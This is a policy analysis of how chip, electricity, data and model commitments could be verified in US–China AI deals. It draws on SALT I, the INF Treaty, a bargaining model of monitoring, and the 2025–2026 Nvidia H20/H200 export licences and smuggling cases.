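# How well chip, electricity, data and model commitments could be verified in US–China AI deals

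## What it means to verify a commitment, and what the two countries could trade

The United States and China lead the world in artificial intelligence, and each has assets the other could use. American companies design the best AI chips, own most of the computing capacity and build the strongest models. China has spare electricity and an extensive manufacturing base. The two countries can therefore strike deals, and technology controls already affect the meetings between Presidents Trump and Xi. But a promise is worth little if the other side cannot tell whether it is being kept, and how hard that is depends on what was promised.

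If the United States promises China 10,000 chips, Chinese officials can open the crates and count them. American officials would have nothing similar to count if China promised not to train a stronger model than the ones it has. Training produces a file, and it happens inside a building full of computers that might just as well be serving customers.

### How the assets fit together

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which computers adjust step by step as they process training data such as text, code and images. Tens of thousands of specialized chips, wired together in a data center, do this work. They need continuous electricity to compute and to keep cool, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Weakest Link*. The model's owner can then run the finished model on the same chips to serve users, or copy it to another site.

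Compute is the common name for computing work, or for the capacity to do it. AI companies need it to develop, train and deploy their systems, as Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* notes. (Epoch AI is a research group that tracks the chips, data centers and money behind AI.) A plain count of chips measures compute badly, because chips differ so much in power. Analysts therefore convert each type into H100-equivalents, after the Nvidia H100, an American chip that began shipping in 2022:

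H100-equivalents = number of chips × (rated processing power of the chip ÷ rated processing power of an H100)

Counting H100-equivalents instead of chips greatly changes the comparison between the two countries. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, to make 1.5 million of them in 2026, about a quarter of Nvidia's 5.9 million. In H100-equivalents, Huawei's output is 880,000, less than 4 percent of Nvidia's 23 million. A treaty that limited the number of chips would therefore bind the two countries quite differently from one that limited compute. H100-equivalents compare only rated performance and leave out memory and software, and Epoch AI thinks Huawei's chips probably do worse in practice than the measure suggests.

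Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia has the computing capacity of about 81,000 H100s, uses 170 megawatts for computing equipment, and has a capital cost of $6.4 billion. The estimate draws on satellite images, a model of how much power the cooling equipment can support, company disclosures and information about the chips available to Huawei. The rooftop cooling helps estimate the site's power, which in turn helps estimate its chips, but none of this evidence shows what data the chips process or what models they produce.

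### Verification and monitoring

Verification means judging from evidence whether a party is keeping a commitment. Collecting that evidence is called monitoring. For example, a government might monitor by photographing a new data center from a satellite, then verify by deciding whether the data center breaks an agreement. Two governments can reach different decisions from the same photograph.

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) reviews ten ways to detect forbidden training runs and data centers that a government is actively trying to hide. Half are national technical means, which is monitoring that a state does alone, without the other side's permission. Satellites and intercepted signals are the classic tools. For AI, the list includes customs records, data on power use, financial intelligence and insiders willing to talk.

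Cooperative monitoring is monitoring to which the watched state agrees, such as inspections, data exchanges or on-site sensors. Wasil and colleagues consider inspectors in data centers, chip factories and AI developers, as well as chips that would report their own location or forbidden uses. Such chips would require agreement from both the state and the manufacturers. States hesitate to accept cooperative monitoring because access that proves compliance may also reveal secrets. Cooperative monitoring and monitoring without the state's agreement can support each other. For example, the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, uses satellite images to check what governments tell it and to plan its visits.

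### Missed violations, false alarms and late warnings

Monitors can miss a violation (a false negative) or accuse a party that has kept its word (a false alarm). Negotiators tend to worry about false negatives, but false alarms can also wreck an agreement, and they can outnumber correct alarms when violations are rare. Suppose, for illustration, that monitors watch 200 large data centers, two of which break the rules, and that their method flags 90 percent of violators and 5 percent of compliant sites. They should expect about two correct alarms and ten false ones. Each false alarm leads to a demand for access or a public accusation, and if monitors respond by requiring stronger evidence, they will miss more real violations.

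Wasil and colleagues recommend using several methods at once, which helps because the strengths of one can make up for the weaknesses of another. Three independent methods that each catch half of all violations would together miss only one in eight. However, false alarms also accumulate. If each method wrongly flags 5 percent of innocent sites, at least one of the three will flag about 14 percent of them. Both results assume that the methods fail independently, which is optimistic. A single site on a river could combine two of the evasion techniques that Wasil and colleagues list: placing a data center inside a power plant, which masks its electricity use, and pumping its heat into a large body of water, which hides it from infrared cameras.

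Estimates of chip smuggling into China show how much uncertainty these errors leave. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled through 2025, a more than fivefold range. The range allows for errors in the main sources, public indictments and press reports, which may include false allegations and surely omit some real cases.

A correct finding can still come too late. Wasil and colleagues ask for warning before the violator has gained any meaningful advantage, and how much time that allows depends on the asset. Epoch AI projects that the Inner Mongolia site will grow from 81,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028, so a foreign government has more than a year to watch the expansion. A training run on chips already in place may give far less notice. An H100 performs at most about 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second in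 the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. If the site's 81,000 equivalents worked together at 40 percent of that rate, they would take about four days to complete 10<sup>25</sup> operations, roughly the amount used to train the most powerful models of 2024. A run a hundred times larger would occupy the site for about a year. An agreement might set a compute threshold, an amount of compute above which a government must declare a training run or forgo it. The level of that threshold would partly determine how long the other side had to catch a breach.

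### Delivering and refraining

Under a commitment to deliver, a country hands something over and the recipient can check it on arrival. A commitment to refrain is a promise not to have or do something, so checking it requires evidence that the country doesn't have the thing or isn't doing it. Each asset allows both kinds of commitment, as these hypothetical examples show.

| Asset | Commitment to deliver | Commitment to refrain |
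|---|---|---|
| Chips | The United States ships China an agreed number of chips | China keeps its total stock of AI chips below a ceiling |
| Data centers | One country gives the other's companies working capacity in a finished site | Neither country builds a site above an agreed size |
| Electricity | China supplies transformers for the American grid | Neither country connects more than an agreed number of megawatts to AI sites |
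| Training data | A company hands over a licensed dataset | Companies do not train on copied outputs of the other country's models |
| Models | A developer publishes a model's weights | Neither country trains a model above an agreed level of ability |

A search that finds no cheating is strong evidence of compliance only if it would probably have found any cheating that existed. Suppose an official puts the probability of cheating at p before a search, and the search has a probability d of exposing any cheating. If the search finds nothing, the probability of cheating falls to p(1 − d) ÷ (1 − pd). An official who starts at 20 percent ends at about 2 percent if the search catches nine cheats in ten, but at 18 percent if it catches one in ten. A ceiling on chips is therefore much harder to check than a shipment of chips, because to check a ceiling, inspectors must account for every place where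 a chip could be.

Deliveries are simpler to verify, but they often come with a promise to refrain from something. An American government that lets chips go to Chinese companies may want assurance that those companies will not pass them to the army, and counting the chips at the port cannot provide that assurance. Data and models add another difficulty. A company that hands over a dataset can keep a copy, unlike a seller who ships a chip. A developer that releases an open-weight model, publishing its weights so that anyone can run and test it, may also hold back a stronger one.

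### Who holds what in late 2026

The American advantage is largest in chips and total compute. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026, from customs records, that 72 percent of the AI compute added worldwide since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including chips that China makes itself. Customs records can support such an estimate because the trade has a bottleneck. Nearly all advanced AI chips are packaged in Taiwan, according to a Taiwanese news report by 何 (2026), *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*. The same report gives China's share by number of chips as 18 percent. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts total AI compute worldwide at 17.1 million H100-equivalents.

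Other estimates of the gap are similar. Dan Wang's *America and China*, published by Freedom Frequency, gives the United States roughly seven times China's compute, and Parrack's *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (2026) gives it nine times. Both figures depend on how well anyone can observe China's compute. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat data on Chinese computing clusters as lower bounds, because coverage is limited and the country's infrastructure is opaque. They left China out of their chart of planned clusters.

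The gap also depends on what Washington permits. *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 analysis by the research firm Rhodium Group, compares American compute with all the compute available to Chinese firms. If the United States enforces strict controls on chip exports, smuggling and Chinese use of American chips through the cloud, Rhodium Group expects the ratio to reach twelve to one in 2027. If Washington bargains with Beijing and lets Chinese firms rent compute from American cloud companies, Rhodium Group expects a ratio of five to one or three to one by 2030, depending on how fast China's own chip production grows. The United States could therefore concede compute in measurable amounts.

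The American lead in models is shorter and less precisely measured. Wang puts it at six to nine months. On December 3, 2026, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) placed Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, 93 days behind the best closed models. Public test scores cover only models that companies have released, so they cannot show how far apart the best internal models are. China leads in the spread of open-weight models. Chan (2026) testified to a US House committee that Chinese models had overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them.

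Training data is harder to assign to either side. Chan described Chinese laboratories, set up with help from local governments, where human operators produce data for training robots. He also described campaigns in which, according to American rivals, Chinese companies collected the outputs of American models to train their own.

China's clearest advantages are in power generation and manufacturing. Its reserve margin, the generating capacity left over at peak demand, has never fallen below 80 percent, twice what a grid needs, according to Stanford figures reported by The Next Web (2026). In the latest year with data, China installed 295,000 industrial robots and the United States installed 34,200.

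China's advantage in electricity comes more from having power available than from its low price. ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* compared a 400-megawatt data center in each country, with industrial electricity at about 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in China and 9 in the United States. Over three years, power would cost $350 million at the Chinese site and just under $600 million at the American one, while chips and construction would cost billions in either country. ChinaTalk describes Chinese data centers standing idle, partly because they lack advanced chips, and American builders struggling with scarce electricity and slow permits.

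Each country therefore has a surplus of roughly what the other lacks. These are the usual conditions for an offset, in which the two sides trade concessions on different assets. For instance, the United States might ease its limits on chips, and in return China might supply grid equipment or accept a limit on its models.

Whether such offsets are possible may depend on monitoring. Wasil and colleagues think that nations might be much more likely to agree on rules that they can reliably verify. A stronger claim is that the United States and China can trade only what both can monitor, so offsets between them will lean toward hardware. The first part of this claim would fail if governments exchanged promises that they could not check and the exchange held. The second part assumes that chips, buildings and power lines are easier to observe than data and models. It would fail if hardware proved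 easy to hide or if outsiders could learn enough about models by testing them. The claim also requires that both sides can monitor, and Washington might be unable to check a promise in China that Beijing could check in the United States from company filings and an open press.

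## Nuclear launchers in SALT I: limiting what satellites could count

The United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar verification problem with nuclear missiles. In May 1972, after two and a half years of Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I), President Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed two agreements. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty restricted defenses against missiles, and the Interim Agreement froze the number of launchers for long-range nuclear missiles for five years. Neither gave inspectors access to the other country. A State Department history, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*, mentions intensive research into ways of verifying an agreement without such access.

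A launcher is the silo or submarine tube that holds and fires a missile. Silos take a long time to build and don't move, so analysts could count them in satellite photographs, though not the warheads on the missiles inside. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) credits satellite surveillance with making SALT I possible.

### What the agreement froze

The two sides froze their forces at unequal levels. In the table, the launcher and submarine figures come from the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*, and the bomber figures come from the State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the National Security Council*, which record a discussion with Nixon in early 1973.

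| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles | 1,054 | 1,618 |
| Submarine launchers in 1972 | 656 | 740 |
| Ceiling on submarine launchers | 710 | 950 |
| Ceiling on modern missile submarines | 44 | 62 |
| Heavy bombers | 550, no limit | 140, no limit |
| Warheads per missile | no limit | no limit |

Each side could put more launchers on submarines than it had in 1972, but only by dismantling an equal number of older launchers. The totals would therefore stay at about 2,360 for the Soviet Union and 1,710 for the United States.

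The figure of 1,618 was an American estimate. The agreement's text, reproduced in Aerospace Corporation's *Interim Agreement* (2021), gives no number for land-based launchers and only forbids both sides to start building more. American analysts therefore had to detect new silos, but did not need Moscow to confirm how many it already had.

Article V protected each country's ability to monitor the other. Each would check compliance with its own national technical means, and would not interfere with the other's or deliberately conceal things from them. The State Department (1972) told Nixon that the same clause in the ABM Treaty would, for example, prohibit interference with a satellite in orbit. The rule against concealment had a gap, since neither country had to change its existing construction practices. Either country could raise suspicious findings in a joint commission.

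The agreement did not cover missiles on mobile launchers. American negotiators wanted to ban them because they would be hard to verify, but the Soviets refused, arguing that neither side had any. The American delegation dropped the demand and declared that it would consider any deployment of such missiles inconsistent with the agreement's objectives.

SALT I's limits on visible features also did little to restrain new, larger Soviet missiles, although American analysts could count them well. Washington worried most about very large Soviet missiles, and the two sides agreed not to convert silos for light missiles into silos for modern heavy ones, and not to enlarge any silo by more than 10 to 15 percent. But they never agreed on what made a missile heavy. In 1974 the Soviet Union began replacing one of its light missiles, the SS-11, with the SS-19, whose volume was more than 60 percent greater,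 according to Heritage Foundation's *SALT I Revisited* (1979), a hostile account of the agreement. Minutes published by the State Department show that Defense Secretary James Schlesinger told a later National Security Council meeting that the new Soviet missiles would have three or four times the throw weight (the payload a missile can deliver) of those they replaced. William Colby, the CIA director, pointed out that each new type had a distinctive silo, which would help his analysts monitor it.

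### Why Washington accepted fewer launchers

Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, told the Council in 1973 that the United States had conceded an advantage in quantity in return for one in quality. The United States led in bombers and had missiles carrying multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles (MIRVs), warheads that can each be aimed at a different target. The Soviet Union had not yet tested any MIRVs, and the Interim Agreement allowed the United States to keep fitting them to its land-based Minuteman and sea-based Poseidon missiles.

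The United States also gave up little by freezing launchers. The Soviet Union was building eight or nine missile submarines a year and could have had 80 to 85 modern ones within five years, according to the White House notes transcribed as *Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972). The next American class could not have arrived before 1978 or 1979. Kissinger believed the United States had obtained the agreement only because it had a missile defense program under way. The ABM Treaty then restricted that program, so the Americans accepted a limit on their defenses as an offset for the limit on Soviet missiles.

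Leaving MIRVs and bombers unlimited was another concession, and it required no monitoring. Moscow did not have to count American warheads because Washington had promised nothing about them. The limits in SALT I therefore covered only what both sides could monitor, although the bargain as a whole depended on weapons they could not count.

Warheads then multiplied on the frozen launchers. An October 1974 document in the Ford Library lists 496 Poseidon missiles with MIRVs in the American force. Each typically carried about ten warheads, so 496 launchers under the agreement held roughly 5,000. The Soviet Union followed from 1974, deploying four new types of land-based missile, three of which had MIRVs. Schlesinger, who ran the CIA in early 1973, had calculated that existing Soviet missiles could carry about 12,000 warheads if the Soviets matched American technology, though he thought they would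 choose fewer, more powerful ones.

White House aides had anticipated this criticism. The National Security Archive's *Special SALT Briefing Notes* include the objection that the Soviets could catch up in MIRVs while the United States could not catch up in launchers. The objection had merit, because the technological lead that offset the American concession on launchers could disappear while the agreement was still in force.

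In 1974 American negotiators tried to renew the exchange by asking for more missiles with MIRVs to make up for having fewer launchers. In a press briefing at the Vladivostok summit that year, preserved by the Ford Library, an American official said it had been difficult to relate an advantage in total numbers to one in multiple warheads. The two governments stopped trying to trade one for the other. A joint statement, also in the Ford Library, based the next treaty on equality, with agreed totals for all delivery vehicles and for missiles with MIRVs. Monitors could observe missile tests, so the SALT II treaty of 1979 used a counting rule that avoided the need to look inside silos. If a country had tested a type of missile with MIRVs, every missile of that type counted as having them.

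### When a deal can do without inspectors

Arms races are expensive, so rivals should often prefer to agree on the same balance of power without paying for the weapons. Coe and Vaynman argue that the usual explanation for why they race anyway, fear of secret cheating, is incomplete because a state could remove that fear by letting its rival monitor it. They built a model to work out when a state would do this.

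In the model, two states bargain over something they both want, worth 1 in every period. One of them might arm, and the other watches it. (They get similar results when both can arm and both watch.) Each period goes as follows:

1. The watching state either offers a division of the prize or takes a costly action, such as going to war or building up its own forces.
2. The other state decides whether to admit monitors, then accepts or rejects the offer.
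3. If it accepts, it decides in secret whether to spend money on arming. If the attempt succeeds, everyone finds out, and the newly armed state can demand a larger share.
4. If the attempt fails, the watching state may or may not detect it, and the next period begins.

Without a deal, the state that can arm tries to. The watching state tolerates this or responds with a costly action, and either way the two waste resources. Under a deal, the watching state offers better terms for as long as it detects no arming. A deal without inspections can hold if

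δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ(W − V)

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| δ | Weight that a state gives to payoffs one period later | 0.95 |
| λ | Chance that one period of secret arming succeeds | 0.1 |
| τ | Chance that the watching state detects an attempt that has not succeeded | to be found |
| k | Cost of one period of arming | 0.2 |
| S | What the two states gain together from having a deal | 2 |
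| W | What the arming state can expect once it has the new weapons | 15 |
| V | What it can expect if the deal collapses before then | 5 |

The right side of the inequality is the temptation to cheat, which is the gain from new weapons times the chance of getting them, minus the cost of trying. The left side is the expected penalty. The watching state can offer at most S for compliance, and the cheater loses that reward if the arming succeeds and becomes public, or if it fails and the watching state detects the attempt.

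With the example values, the temptation is −0.2 + 0.95 × 0.1 × 10 = 0.75. The penalty is 0.95 × 2 × (0.1 + 0.9τ), or 0.19 + 1.71τ. The deal holds only if the detection rate, τ, is at least 0.33. If the new weapons were more valuable, so that W − V was 12 instead of 10, the required rate would rise to about 0.44. A costlier arms race would lower it. With S at 4 instead of 2 and W − V back at 10, a rate of 0.11 would be enough.

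A cheater usually has to keep trying, so its risk of being caught grows over time. With a one-in-three chance of detection in each period, a state that armed in every period until it succeeded or was caught would succeed only about a quarter of the time.

The inequality helps explain why satellites were good enough for SALT I. Silos took long enough to build that satellites could photograph them repeatedly, which made τ high. Each side already had more than a thousand silos, so a few more would have changed little, which made W − V small. Coe and Vaynman similarly argue that a limit of one hundred warheads needs less monitoring than a limit of zero, because cheating on a limit of zero would shift the balance of power more.

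The model leaves out false alarms. Coe and Vaynman expect that a modest rate of them would not change the results much, but the higher the rate, the harder a deal is to sustain, because a state that expects punishment even when it complies has less reason to comply.

### What inspectors might learn

If satellites and spies cannot detect enough, a deal needs inspectors, and the secrets they see could help their own side in a war or an arms race. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency–security trade-off, and it adds a second condition:

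1 + δU − k + δ[λW + (1 − λ)V] ≤ 1 ÷ (1 − δ)

U is what the watching state could expect from starting a conflict while its inspectors had access. The left side combines what that state could get by breaking the deal and exploiting what the inspectors had learned with what the other state could get by expelling them and arming. The right side is the value of the whole prize over time. If the left side is larger, no division of the prize will keep both states in the deal.

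In the example, the prize is worth 20. Without inspections, a conflict would give 5 to the state that might arm and 13 to the watching state, and destroy the remaining 2. If inspections raised the watching state's payoff from conflict above about 14.2, no deal would be possible, however well they detected cheating. A deal must also still meet the detection requirement, with payoffs adjusted if the watching state would now respond to cheating with a conflict.

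The model implies that the two states could always make a deal, however strong the temptation to cheat, if inspections gave away nothing useful. This assumes that enough access can make detection as close to certain as necessary, which is plausible for missile factories but much less so for an activity that fits in any ordinary laboratory.

How much an inspection reveals depends partly on the weapon. Small weapons that a state can make quickly, at many sites or in plants that resemble civilian ones require more intrusive searches. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe later classified technologies along similar lines. It also depends on what else is at the site. Inspecting a civilian reactor in a country with a free press may reveal little new, while inspecting an army base in a closed country may reveal a great deal. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes the same difficulty with AI data centers,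 where one cluster of chips may serve commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programs.

### Limits that failed and limits that worked

Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not aircraft or armies. A warship took years to build, usually in the open. The British Admiralty considered inspection "clearly unnecessary" for checking the number of ships or the size of their guns. Spies were worse at detecting small excesses in tonnage, but the Admiralty thought those marginal. Limits on aircraft were much harder to check, because a factory that made civilian planes could soon make bombers.

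Inspectors could have dealt with that problem, as Allied supervisors had done in Germany after the First World War. But Coe and Vaynman found British documents in which officials worried that inspectors would see how dangerously low some stocks of war material had fallen. Britain's safety depended on other countries not knowing this. If France found out, it might also stop believing that Britain could defend it against Germany. Britain therefore opposed inspections to keep its shortages secret.

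Iraq had a similar reason to obstruct United Nations inspectors. It had suspended its weapons of mass destruction programs by 1996, although it planned to resume them when sanctions ended. The office responsible for hiding those programs also protected Saddam Hussein from assassination and coups, and the United States was supporting attempts to overthrow him. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. Officials in Washington took Iraq's obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003. Refusing to admit inspectors is weak evidence of cheating when an honest government would also have reason to refuse.

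Negotiators on nuclear testing could choose a broad ban that required inspections or a narrower one that did not. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so a complete ban would have required visits to suspicious sites. In early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and the United States asked for seven. According to Daley, the numbers reflected how much uncertainty each government was willing to accept, rather than a technical calculation. The sides also disagreed about procedures and treaty language. The treaty they signed later that year banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground.

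In 1964 the United States proposed freezing the number of missiles, bombers and missile defenses on both sides, with extensive inspections. The Soviet Union refused. Coe and Vaynman show in an appendix that American officials privately doubted they could accept the inspections either, because Soviet inspectors might learn about American warheads. Eight years later, after satellites had improved, the two sides agreed to a similar freeze in SALT I. The negotiators also limited launchers instead of missiles, because analysts could see launchers in satellite images.

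This comparison is not a clean test of the theory. The United States had been recovering film from spy satellites since 1960, so what had changed by 1972 was how much the satellites could detect and how far officials trusted them. The balance of forces had also changed. A freeze in 1964 would have left the Soviet Union behind in numbers, and Coe and Vaynman acknowledge that Moscow objected partly for that reason. By 1972 a freeze would preserve a Soviet lead in launchers.

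### How a new inspection design made the INF Treaty possible

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 is stronger evidence because the inspections changed before the deal. The treaty eliminated American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers. These missiles were smaller than silo-based missiles and traveled on mobile launchers, often at night, so satellites could not track them reliably.

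In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections at any time and in any place. The Soviets refused, and American officials gradually realized that their own factories would have to admit Soviet inspectors. Officials nicknamed the plan the "Fruit Loops" proposal, since it would have let the Soviets inspect a breakfast cereal plant. They also worried about exposing stealth technology, radar and industrial processes, and the CIA recommended giving up on inspections altogether.

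One Soviet factory made both the SS-20, which the treaty would ban, and the SS-25, which it would allow. The two missiles looked alike from outside and had the same first stage. Opening every missile container would have revealed far more about the SS-25 than Moscow would accept. But the second stages differed in size, and American engineers developed an X-ray sensor that could measure them through the closed container. Inspectors would stay at the factory gate and scan what came out.

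In late 1983, after the first round of negotiations broke down, the Defense Department asked Sandia National Laboratories for ideas about monitoring factory gates. Sandia later built a full-scale demonstration site. Under the treaty, each side continuously monitored one of the other's factories and inspected other sites at short notice. American officials understood that the Soviets could still hide some violations, but accepted this in return for better protection of American secrets. The Soviets remained cautious even after the treaty took effect and complained that the scanner's images were several centimeters larger than the rules allowed.

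Besides the sensor, the Soviet leadership's view of inspections also changed. By 1986 political leaders had decided that their generals opposed inspections largely to hide waste and disorganization. When the Politburo discussed inspections of conventional forces that August, the chief of the General Staff objected that foreigners would "see all that shame," and the politicians overruled him. At one point the Soviets offered more access than Washington wanted. Coe and Vaynman treat this as a new judgment about how much inspections would harm Soviet security, which fits their model, but acting on that judgment required leaders willing to override the army.

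### Domestic politics and the pursuit of advantage

Some scholars think domestic politics is the main obstacle to arms control. Hawks in Washington, for example, often said that no proposed monitoring would catch Soviet cheating. Coe and Vaynman reply that hawks and doves disagreed about how likely cheating was and how much it would matter. If inspections revealed no secrets, the two governments could adopt the level of monitoring that the most skeptical group demanded.

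This works only if some level of monitoring would satisfy the skeptics. Daley, drawing on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, describes how opponents of a complete test ban argued that a country could muffle an underground explosion by setting it off in a large cavity. This was technically possible, but the opponents assumed it would be easy and treated any remaining chance of evasion as a reason to reject the ban. Better monitoring would not win over someone who opposes the agreement for other reasons, so domestic politics can block a deal even when the trade-off is mild.

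Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, observes that states often seek agreements that restrict their rivals more than themselves. Coe and Vaynman reply that even a government that wants superiority should prefer to get it as cheaply as possible, so the desire for advantage cannot by itself explain why deals fail. Their reply is a good answer about whether states make deals, but it is weaker on which weapons they choose to limit.

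In SALT I, monitoring determined which limits were feasible, and each side then pressed for the feasible limits that suited it. Heavy bombers are large and sit on airfields, and American officials were confident enough in their count of Soviet bombers to put it at 140. The agreement still left bombers out, and the United States had almost four times as many. MIRVs could also be monitored early in their development. In 1973, Kissinger recalled that Nixon had rejected limits on the American MIRV program four years earlier, when it was in its infancy, and he called that decision wise. The Soviet program had now reached the same stage, and he warned that Washington had perhaps a year and a half to restrain it before testing made an agreement impossible to verify.

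Governments have also exchanged promises that they could not check. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in April 1972, a month before SALT I, bans biological weapons but still has no standing verification system. The United States gave up little by joining, since it had already renounced these weapons in 1969. The Soviet Union also joined, but secretly built an enormous biological weapons program. Even after that program became known, the United States opposed stronger monitoring in 1991, mainly to protect its own research on biological defense.

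## Chip shipments: the H20 and H200 licences and the smuggling record

Chips should be the easiest AI asset to include in a bargain because they are physical objects, only a few companies can make the best ones, and every sale produces an invoice. Washington has twice let Nvidia sell restricted chips to China on conditions, first the H20 in August 2025 and then the H200 in early 2026. Both governments could check the deliveries, but they found it much harder to check the promises attached to them. Smugglers also moved large numbers of chips without a licence.

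### The H20 and the revenue share

Nvidia built the H20 for the Chinese market, cutting its processing power to comply with American export limits. In April 2025 the Trump administration began requiring a license for it anyway. In August Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15 percent of its revenue from H20 sales to China, and the administration began issuing licenses. The chipmaker AMD accepted the same terms for a similar chip.

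Washington could easily have checked the payment, because Nvidia publishes audited accounts and records each shipment. But there was little to collect, because Nvidia reported H20 sales of only about $50 million in the following quarter, and 15 percent of that is about $7.5 million.

Beijing was discouraging Chinese companies from buying Nvidia's chips. On July 31, 2025, China's internet regulator had summoned Nvidia to explain suspected backdoors in the H20, meaning hidden features that could let outsiders track a chip or shut it down. The regulator cited calls in the US Congress for location tracking on exported chips. Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors, kill switches or spyware.

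A Chinese buyer can count the chips and measure their speed, but cannot easily confirm that chips with tens of billions of transistors have no hidden functions. The sale therefore came with an implied commitment not to include any, and this time Beijing was the side that could not check.

### The H200 terms

The H200 has the same rated processing power as the H100, more than six times that of the H20. President Trump announced in December 2025 that he would allow sales to China, and the Commerce Department issued a rule in January 2026. The rule allowed Nvidia to sell China at most half as much H200 computing power as it had sold to American customers. It required an independent US laboratory to test the chips, and it required buyers to screen their own customers and keep the chips from military users.

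Washington's share rose to 25 percent, which it collected as a tariff. Nvidia sent the chips through the United States so that the tariff would apply, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). An import tariff avoids the constitutional ban on taxing exports, and the detour also let American officials count the chips.

| Term | Could Washington check it? | Could Beijing check it? |
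|---|---|---|
| 25 percent payment | Yes, from customs entries and Nvidia's accounts | Partly, from Nvidia's published accounts |
| Cap tied to American sales | Yes, from Nvidia's sales records | Only the Chinese half of the ratio |
| Performance of the chips | Yes, by testing them before shipment | Yes, by testing them on arrival |
| No military use | Weakly: it could vet buyers, but had little access after delivery | Yes, by inspecting its own companies |
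| No hidden tracking or shutdown (a Chinese concern outside the rule) | Largely, by questioning Nvidia | No, although it might find a backdoor if one existed |

By late February 2026, Nvidia had licenses to sell small amounts of H200s to China but had sold nothing under them. It told investors it did not know whether Beijing would let any in. In July, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) reported more licensed buyers but negligible deliveries.

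The first H200s reached the Chinese technology companies ByteDance and Tencent in August, after Beijing began granting import licenses case by case. The US allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, but most had to stay outside the mainland, according to James (2026), *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. In practice this meant Hong Kong, which could not supply enough power to run them, according to *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* in Tom's Hardware.

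That month Nvidia still forecast no data-center revenue from China (Stan, *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue*, 2026). It then sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips there in its third quarter, all from Hopper, the generation that includes the H200. If they cost about $27,000 each, that is around 90,000 chips. On November 17 the company said it was no longer shipping them (Deccan Chronicle, *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval*, 2026). Washington still allows H200 sales case by case.

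None of these reversals followed a dispute over whether anyone had broken the terms. Beijing first kept out chips that Washington was willing to sell, and Nvidia later gave up sales that both governments had licensed. The main terms were easy to verify, but that did not make the parties want the trade.

### Tracing chips to their owners

Outsiders can trace many AI chips because only a few companies make them and their key parts. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all advanced AI chips and also dominates the packaging that joins each processor to its memory. Only three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make the high-bandwidth memory that these chips need, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of how governments might enforce limits on AI. An analyst can estimate production from the packaging and memory supply, then use company sales records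 to see who bought the chips.

Customs data show only roughly where the chips went. A customs entry typically gives a category of goods, a weight and a value, so analysts have to guess the price to estimate the number of chips. For instance, $1 billion of eight-chip servers would contain 20,000 chips if each server cost $400,000, and 32,000 if each cost $250,000. Goods may also cross several borders before anyone installs them.

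Using data from Epoch AI, Koopmanschap and Barten count 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of these to the companies that own them. About 1.12 million of the rest are listed under China as a whole, without a named company. Another 3.36 million belong to smaller known companies and unidentified owners.

The last group creates the most uncertainty about China. If a tenth of those chips were in China, the 1.12 million attributed to it would be about 23 percent too low. That figure is 5.5 percent of the world total, while the October estimate based on customs records put China's share at 18 percent. The two counts used different methods and may not cover the same chips, so the gap does not measure the error in either one. But a negotiator who wanted a ceiling on China's stock would first have to decide which count to believe.

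Tracing the chips' owner also doesn't reveal which building holds them. That takes other evidence, such as satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten propose following each new chip from the factory through testing and packaging to installation in a monitored facility. They consider this technically feasible with today's supply chain, but did not assess whether governments and companies would accept it.

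### What prosecutors have found

American criminal cases give the firmest evidence of smuggling, though they cover only a small part of it. In November 2025 prosecutors in Florida charged four people over a scheme that had sent 400 of Nvidia's older A100 chips to China. The following month the Justice Department announced that a Texas businessman and his company had pleaded guilty in a case involving at least $160 million of H100s and H200s. Prosecutors said workers in that scheme replaced Nvidia's labels with those of a fake company.

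A much larger case followed in March 2026, when the department charged three people with illegally diverting servers worth $2.5 billion. *美媒：美国多家网络安全公司支持一项旨在防止人工智能芯片走私到中国和其他国家的法案* (2026), a summary of an NBC report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, mentions the charges. According to the indictment, servers were sold to a company in Southeast Asia, and at least $510 million worth went on to China within a few weeks in spring 2025. The defendants allegedly set out thousands of dummy servers in place of the real ones to deceive auditors.

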